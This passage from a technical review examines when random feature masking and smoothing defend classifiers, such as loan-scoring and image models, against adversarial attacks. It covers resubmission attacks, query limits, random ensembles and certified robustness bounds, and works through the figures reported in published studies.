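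A random gate acts like input noise that scales with the feature's value. If a gate has average value $\bar{m}$, its output is $mx = \bar{m}x + (m - \bar{m})x$, and the second term is the noise, which is zero when the feature is 0. A trained gate with a mean of 1.5 and $\sigma = 0.5$ before clipping has a standard deviation of about 0.13 after clipping, so a feature of 0.5 gets noise of about 0.065. That is several times the 0.01 or 0.02 used in the image tests, but this gate is fully open on 84% of draws and adds all its noise on the rest.

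Gate noise could therefore slow a query attack considerably. Suppose a linear model gives equal weight to 25 such features, and the attacker tests a change of 0.1 to one of them. By the earlier calculation for ranking noisy candidates, the attacker needs about 60 queries per candidate to be right 95% of the time, compared with one query if the gates are fixed.

Larger changes are much easier to detect. Changing all 25 features by 0.1 uses an L2 budget of 0.5 and moves the score by about seven times the standard deviation of the noise, so the attacker can usually tell from one query whether it worked. The attacker has to know which way to move each feature, but on a loan application this is often obvious, because more income and less debt look better. Gate noise therefore protects the model most when the attacker has to discover many small effects one at a time.

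### When one success is enough

Lucas and colleagues argue that randomness makes a model easier to defeat if the attacker can keep trying. They call this the Nag Factor, after children who repeat a request until their parents give in. The attacker submits the same input again and again and needs to see only the predicted label. If each submission succeeds with probability $p$ and every prediction uses a fresh mask, the chance of at least one success in $N$ tries is

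$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

| Chance per submission | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 5% | 22.6% | 64.2% | 99.4% |
| 20% | 67.2% | 98.8% | Almost 100% |

If the defender draws one mask and uses it for every prediction, a perturbation that works on 5% of masks still has a 5% chance of working on the first try, but if it fails then, it will fail on every later try.

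Lucas and colleagues calculated how often randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, would misclassify ordinary CIFAR-10 test images at least once over repeated submissions. Accuracy fell as the number of submissions grew if the defence used fresh noise for each one, even with 100 votes per prediction, but stayed constant if it reused the same noise.

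This weakens the argument that noise protects a model by making searches harder. The attacker can stop searching after finding a perturbation that works on a few masks, then submit it repeatedly until it succeeds. Voting over many masks prevents most of these lucky successes, but Qin and colleagues warn that it also gives the attacker more accurate answers to guide the search. Adding votes therefore improves protection against resubmission but weakens protection against search.

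Random masking can help an attacker who needs to succeed only once, as when a single approval releases the money for a loan or a single missed detection lets malware run. It hurts an attacker whose input must succeed every time. For example, a bank might rescore an account every night and freeze it after any fraud alert. A perturbation that works on 90% of masks gets through all 20 nights only 12% of the time. With fixed gates, a perturbation that works on the first night keeps working as long as the account data stay the same.

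### Rate limits, fixed seeds and detection

Limiting the number of queries protects against both searches and resubmission. If a lender allows three applications per person, a perturbation with a 5% chance of success per submission has only a 14% chance of succeeding at least once. However, honest applicants who correct a mistake also use up their attempts, and an attacker with many identities can get around the limit.

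A query limit also protects models with fixed gates, so not all of the protection comes from the noise. If an attack needs 200 queries with fixed gates and 4,000 with random ones, the noise makes a difference only when the limit is between those numbers. A limit of 100 would stop the attack even without the noise, while the attack would succeed under a limit of 10,000 with either kind of gate. MOEVA, the genetic search in the tabular benchmarks, tries about 10,000 candidates per input by default, so even a generous limit would stop it without any noise. No query limit stops a transfer attack prepared on another model.

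The defender can also stop an attacker from resubmitting the same application until a lucky mask gives the desired answer. If a secret key and the application data set the random seed for the mask, an identical application always gets the same answer. This takes little extra computation, but an attacker can still get a new mask by changing the stated income by one dollar. Rounding the data before choosing the mask makes such changes less useful, except near the rounding boundaries.

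A fixed seed for each applicant closes this loophole, because resubmitting with changed data no longer changes the mask. But all of that applicant's queries then go to the same network, so the noise no longer slows the search for a perturbation that works. Using one seed for everyone has the same drawback, and a perturbation found with one account may also work with others.

Detecting repeated queries works well alongside random masks, because an attacker has to submit the same or nearly the same input many times to average out the randomness. Fu and colleagues note that detection based on past queries limits how many queries an attacker can make. Qin and colleagues point out that an attacker can spread the queries over a long period, so the defender has to store a long history and compare every new query with it. For a lender, detection may also cause false alarms, since honest customers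 resubmit corrected applications and different people can have almost identical records in a table with few features.

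## When randomness protects against an attacker who knows the defence

An attacker may have the weights, know the distribution of the masks and average over thousands of them, but still not know which mask the next prediction will use. This uncertainty protects the model only if different masks have different weaknesses. A vote over many masks can also provide a certificate of robustness, but only if each mask hides most of the features that the attacker might change.

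### Choosing a perturbation before the draw

The protection gained by hiding the mask is the average success of an attacker who sees the mask before choosing a perturbation, minus that of an attacker who must choose before seeing it.

Suppose a model approves a loan when the sum of two masked features is positive. Mask A keeps only feature 1, mask B keeps only feature 2, and both are equally likely. A bad applicant has a value of −0.4 for each feature and can change the features by a total L2 distance of at most 0.5.

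| Change | L2 size | Mask A | Mask B | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise feature 1 by 0.5 | 0.50 | Approves | Rejects | 50% |
| Raise feature 2 by 0.5 | 0.50 | Rejects | Approves | 50% |
| Raise both by 0.35 | 0.49 | Rejects | Rejects | 0% |
| Raise both by 0.41 | 0.58 | Approves | Approves | 100%, but over budget |

An applicant who could see the mask would always succeed, while one who can't see it succeeds half the time. The benefit of hiding the mask depends on the norm. With an L-infinity budget of 0.5, the applicant could raise both features by 0.5 and succeed under either mask.

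Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification*, call this difference the matching penny gap. For one input, it is the share of masks that at least one perturbation can fool, minus the largest share that any single perturbation can fool at once. Here the gap is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. They prove that a random classifier's error under attack equals the average error of its members under attack minus the average gap across inputs.

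If the gap is zero everywhere, a random choice can't beat the best single member. This happens when the members have parallel decision boundaries, because a perturbation that crosses the farthest boundary crosses them all. It also happened in the earlier linear example with 100 features, where one perturbation worked under every mask that left a gate open. At the other extreme, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe infinitely many linear classifiers whose boundaries each touch the edge of the perturbation budget at a different point. An attacker can fool any of them, but only one at a time, so a random choice among them is almost never wrong.

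### The case for random classifiers

Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat defence as a zero-sum game in which the defender picks a classifier and the attacker picks a perturbation for each input. They prove that no pair of deterministic choices is stable, provided the attacker is penalised slightly for changing inputs. The best attack moves inputs that lie near the decision boundary across it. The strip they came from then contains mostly the other class, so the defender should relabel it, but relabelling moves the boundary and exposes a new set of inputs.

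A random mixture of classifiers can be harder to attack than a single classifier. Pinot and colleagues start with any classifier, find a second that is the best response to the optimal attack on the first, and choose between the two at random for each prediction. An attack on one tends to fail on the other. In their toy example, an attacker can fool the original classifier on 8 points. Adversarial training prevents 5 of these attacks but allows 4 new ones, leaving 7. An equal mixture halves the attacker's success rate on 6 of the original points but adds 3 new points where attacks succeed half the time, so the attacker succeeds on 6.5 points on average (8 − 3 + 1.5).

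They prove that, with suitable weights, such a mixture always does better under attack than the classifier it started from. The proof assumes that the attacker does not randomise and incurs the small penalty for changing an input. It does not establish whether some other deterministic classifier could do as well.

In Pinot and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, an adversarially trained network made 80% of the predictions, and a second network, trained on adversarial examples against the first, made the rest. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, the mixture kept 55% accuracy, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained network alone. Without an attack, the mixture was 80% accurate and the single network 83%. The attack used the exact average over the two networks, so sampling error could not have weakened it. Pinot and colleagues point out that the method comes with no certificate.

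### An average that fools nobody

The gain disappeared under a better attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) shows that following the averaged gradient can fail even when the average is exact. It also fails in the loan example. Starting from the original application, PGD with EOT raises both features equally, because their averaged gradients are equal at every step. It ends in the third row of the table, with both features still slightly negative. The model therefore appears perfectly robust, although the best attack succeeds 50% of the time.

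Their attack, ARC, goes through the classifiers one at a time. It estimates the smallest change that would fool each one, combines that change with the perturbation so far, and keeps the result only if the average accuracy does not rise. A ResNet-20 trained by Pinot and colleagues' method had a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 61.1% under PGD with averaging and 40.7% under ARC. A single adversarially trained network scored 45.7% under PGD. The mixture also did worse than the single network on the other architectures and datasets they tested, including ImageNet.

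Ten random restarts did not help the averaged attack. The mixture's accuracy was 63.0%, slightly higher than without restarts, because the restarts found inputs that gave a higher average loss but caused fewer errors. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probability of using each network and attacked with ARC, the best mixture always used the adversarially trained network.

A gated network has too many masks for an attacker to try them all, but a perturbation built for one frozen mask may work on many others. In the loan example, such perturbations succeed half the time while EOT always fails, so an evaluator should not rely on EOT alone.

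*On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proves that a random ensemble's error under attack never exceeds that of its worst member. A deterministic model that averages the members' outputs can do worse than all of them. This guarantee for random ensembles helps little if an attacker can fool the network under any mask.

### When a deterministic classifier can match a random one

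For tasks with two classes, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for any random classifier, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust. Let $s(x)$ be the share of masks under which a model approves application $x$. The random model approves with probability $s(x)$, which is equivalent to drawing a threshold $\alpha$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and approving whenever $s(x) > \alpha$.

Against a bad application, the perturbation that raises $s(x)$ the most is the best attack at every threshold. The random model's error under attack is therefore the average error of these threshold models, at least when $s$ is continuous or takes finitely many values. The best threshold model then does at least as well as the random model.

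In the loan example, a threshold below 0.5 approves applicants who pass under either mask, and a higher one approves only those who pass under both. The bad applicant is always approved under the first rule and never under the second. If only bad applicants attack, the stricter rule is better than random masking, though it also rejects honest applicants with one weak feature. If attackers also tried to get good applications rejected, the lenient rule would fail to stop bad applicants, the stricter rule would fail to protect good ones, and each would only match random masking overall.

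A simpler model, with both gates fixed open, does better than all of these. The applicant's features sum to −0.8, and the nearest approved application is 0.57 away in L2 distance. This exceeds the applicant's budget of 0.5, so no attack works. The same holds for a good applicant with 0.4 for each feature.

Randomness can still help if the designer can train only simple classifiers. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a dataset of four points on which every linear classifier has an error of at least 1/3 under attack, while choosing between two linear classifiers with equal probability gives an error of 1/4. The deterministic classifier that matches this mixture combines both boundaries, so it is not linear. For a gated network, the matching classifier needs the share of votes each class receives over all masks. Estimating that share takes many predictions, and a single network of the same size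 may not be able to reproduce the classifier.

The theorem fails with three or more classes, where no single number ranks the attacker's options. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) studies that case and concludes that randomness can play a crucial role. The tabular benchmarks for stochastic gates all have two classes, so the theorem applies to them.

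*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a practical way to make a random classifier deterministic. The designer draws many sets of random values in advance, stores them, and makes each prediction by majority vote of the classifier's outputs across all the sets. For gates, the designer would store perhaps a thousand masks. Resubmitting the same application then cannot change the result, as with a fixed seed. Lucas and colleagues recommend avoiding randomness in white-box defences wherever possible, partly because deterministic defences are easier to evaluate.

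### A certificate from hidden features

Voting over masks can also prove that some attacks are impossible. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) build a classifier that labels many copies of an input, each with all but $k$ of its $d$ features randomly masked, and returns the most common label.

Suppose an attacker changes $r$ features. If a mask hides all of them, the masked input looks exactly as it did before and the vote under that mask can't change. Only masks that keep at least one changed feature can vote differently, so the vote share of any class moves by at most

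$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\binom{d-r}{k}}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that a random choice of $k$ features avoids all $r$ changed ones. A class with a vote share above $0.5 + \Delta$ is guaranteed to keep its majority after the attack. With 100 features, masks that keep 10 and an attacker who changes 5, $\Delta$ is 0.416, so a prediction is certified if its vote share is above 0.916.

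The table shows how the guarantee depends on $k$ when there are 100 features.

| Features kept | Δ for 5 changed features | Vote share needed | Most changes a unanimous vote can certify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.230 | 0.730 | 12 |
| 10 | 0.416 | 0.916 | 6 |
| 20 | 0.681 | Impossible | 3 |
| 50 | 0.972 | Impossible | 0 |

The proof makes no assumption about the network or the attack. It also lets the attacker change the $r$ features by any amount, so it is a certificate for an L0 budget. It does not cover an attacker who changes all 100 features by 0.05, even though that perturbation has an L2 norm of only 0.5.

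The same bound gives a weaker guarantee for a lender that draws one mask per application. If the model is correct under 95% of masks before the attack, it is still correct under at least 53% of them after any change to 5 features.

### Sampling error and abstention

There are about 17 trillion ways to keep 10 of 100 features, so the model has to estimate the vote from a sample. Levine and Feizi draw 1,000 masks to find the leading class and 10,000 new ones to measure its vote share. Using the same masks for both would overstate the share of a class that led by luck. They then replace the measured share with a lower bound that holds with 95% confidence.

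For example, if the model predicts the same class under 9,300 of 10,000 masks, the lower bound is about 0.926, enough to certify the prediction against 5 changes. With 93 of 100 masks, the measured share is the same, but the bound is only about 0.87, enough for 4 changes. The bound holds with 95% confidence, so each certificate has up to a 5% chance of using a bound higher than the true share.

The model abstains when the leading classes are too close to separate with the available sample. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, it abstained on 5.7% of images when masks kept 5 pixels and 0.5% when they kept 45. A bank would have to send such cases to a person, and an attacker might cause abstentions to create delays. Levine and Feizi count an abstention as a successful attack in their tests.

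### The cost in accuracy

Hiding most of an image lowers accuracy, much more for complicated images than for digits. The table shows the settings with the best median certificates. Misclassified images count as having no certificate in the last column.

| Dataset | Pixels kept | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, masked vote | Median certified change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 45 of 784 | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
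| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

Keeping more pixels improves accuracy but weakens the certificate. With 100 pixels, accuracy on MNIST rises to 98.8% and the median certified change falls to 4 pixels. The certificate is conservative. A query attack on the 45-pixel model needed to change a median of 31 pixels, compared with 9 for an ordinary network.

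The classifier trains on masked images so that it learns to classify from a few pixels. Its input must also mark which pixels are hidden, because a hidden pixel and a black one would otherwise both be 0. Levine and Feizi represent each greyscale pixel $s$ by the pair $(s, 1-s)$ and a hidden pixel by (0, 0). A stochastic gate has no such marker, so a feature whose gate is closed looks the same as one whose value is 0. The certificate would still hold without the marker, but the network would have less information for each vote.

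Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, which is why a classifier can recognise a digit from 6% of them. A table with five informative features and no copies of them has little of this redundancy, so masking would probably reduce accuracy more.

### The same argument for independent gates

The proof extends to stochastic gates that draw their noise independently, although this is a derivation from Levine and Feizi's argument and not a result they report. Let $q_d$ be the probability that gate $d$ is fully closed. If an attacker changes the features in a set $S$, all of their gates are closed at once with probability $\prod_{d \in S} q_d$. Under those masks the vote can't change, so the vote share moves by at most

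$$\Delta_S = 1 - \prod_{d \in S} q_d, \qquad q_d = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_d}{\sigma}\right)$$

The gates must not depend on the input, or the attacker could change their probabilities. If the attacker alters three features whose gates are each open 10% of the time, at least one of those gates is open with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271, so a prediction is certified if its vote share is above 0.5 + 0.271 = 0.771. If the gates are open 90% of the time, that probability rises to 0.999, and no vote share is high enough for certification.

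The next table applies the formula to Gaussian gates with $\sigma = 0.5$.

| Gate mean | Closed | Δ for 1 feature | Δ for 3 features | Vote share needed for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 97.7% | 0.023 | 0.067 | 0.567 |
| −0.5 | 84.1% | 0.159 | 0.405 | 0.905 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.500 | 0.875 | Impossible |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 0.841 | 0.996 | Impossible |
| 1.5 | 0.1% | 0.999 | 1.000 | Impossible |

Even a unanimous vote can certify a change only if $\Delta_S$ is below 0.5, so every gate in $S$ must be closed more than half the time. A gate does this only if its mean is negative, whatever the value of $\sigma$. But a fixed gate with a negative mean is closed, so this certificate covers only changes that could not affect the standard network.

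Feature selection conflicts with certification because training opens the gates of informative features, while a certificate requires those same gates to be closed on most draws.

The bound is somewhat pessimistic because it treats a partly open gate as fully open. A small change to a feature only slightly changes the distribution of values that a partly open gate lets through, and a tighter proof could use this. Such a proof would not help with a gate whose mean is above 1, because that gate is fully open on more than half of the draws. When fully open, it passes on the exact value, so without further assumptions about the network, any change could alter the vote.

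A designer who wants both feature selection and robustness could select features with fixed gates, then train a separate voting model that randomly masks the selected features, mainly those an attacker can change. Suppose there are four of these, each independently visible in 10% of masks, while the rest are always visible. Changing all four then moves the vote by at most 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.344, so a prediction with a vote share above 0.844 is certified against any change to them. If constraints force other features to change too, the calculation must include those. The model would hardly use the four features, so the designer should also compare it with a model that drops them, which is immune to such changes and needs no voting.

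### Gaussian noise and masked words

Randomised smoothing is an older kind of certified vote that adds Gaussian noise to every feature instead of hiding some of them. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the leading class has a vote share of at least $p$, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. With noise of 0.25 and a vote share of 97.7%, for example, the certified radius is 0.5, the standard budget in the tabular benchmarks. The formula does not apply to stochastic gates. It assumes that the noise stays the same when the attacker changes the input, whereas a gate's noise scales with the value of its feature.

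*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (Moon, Joty and colleagues, 2023) combines Gaussian noise and masking in a method called RSMI. RSMI adds noise inside a language model and masks the words the loss is most sensitive to, because an attacker is likely to have changed those. On film reviews, it averaged 77.5% accuracy under three word-substitution attacks, compared with 51.0% without masking at prediction time and 8.1% for an ordinary fine-tuned model. Accuracy on unattacked text was 93.0% with RSMI and 93.1% without it.

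These scores come from tests against particular attacks and are not certified. The certificate comes from the Gaussian noise and doesn't cover the masks. Moon and colleagues also acknowledge that an altered sentence may lie outside the certified radius.

Moon and colleagues also tested random masking without the noise, which is more relevant to gates. When the model hid four random words, attacks succeeded 65.3% of the time with one mask per prediction and 82.6% of the time when the model averaged its predictions over 50 masks. They conclude that random masking had mostly made successful changes harder for the attack to find, without making the model more robust. Levine and Feizi's bound suggests why so little masking gives no guarantee. If a review has 200 words and each mask hides four, each word is visible in 98% of masks, so changing one could shift a class's share of the vote by up to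 98 percentage points.

### Different noise for different features

*Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (Hong, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) extends smoothing to noise that differs between features. Its method, UCAN, divides the change to each feature by that feature's noise before measuring the perturbation. If the vote share is 97.7% and the noise is 0.25 on one feature and 1 on another, an attacker could change the first alone by up to 0.5, or the second alone by up to 2, without affecting the result. The certified L2 radius is still 0.5, because the feature with the least noise determines it.

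On CIFAR-10, UCAN certified 65% of images at an L2 radius of 2.25, while the best earlier method in the comparison certified 23%. This result used a second network to compute the noise for each image from the clean version. Hong and colleagues keep that noise fixed when they consider perturbed versions of the image. In use, the model would receive only the perturbed version and compute its noise from that, so the certificate would not describe the deployed model. The second network can also shift the average of the noise, which could carry information about the clean image that an attacker in the proof cannot remove.

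Noise settings chosen once for a whole dataset avoid this problem. Hong and colleagues report that such settings gave only a "modest improvement" in certified accuracy at a given radius.

The certificate takes a lot of computation for large images. UCAN classifies 100,000 noisy copies of each input. This took 27.4 seconds per ImageNet image on four graphics cards, almost the same as ordinary smoothing. Accuracy on ImageNet was 65% even at a radius of zero. The computation would matter much less for a small tabular network, but none of these studies tested one.

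Adding different amounts of noise to different features could suit tabular data well, because an attacker often can't change some of the features. By the same formula, those features don't limit the certified radius, so the designer can add very little noise to them. If an applicant can misstate income but not repayment history, noise of 0.25 on income and 0.01 on repayment history still gives a radius of 0.5 for changes to income at a 97.7% vote share. With equal noise on both, the model would have to reach that share using much noisier repayment data.
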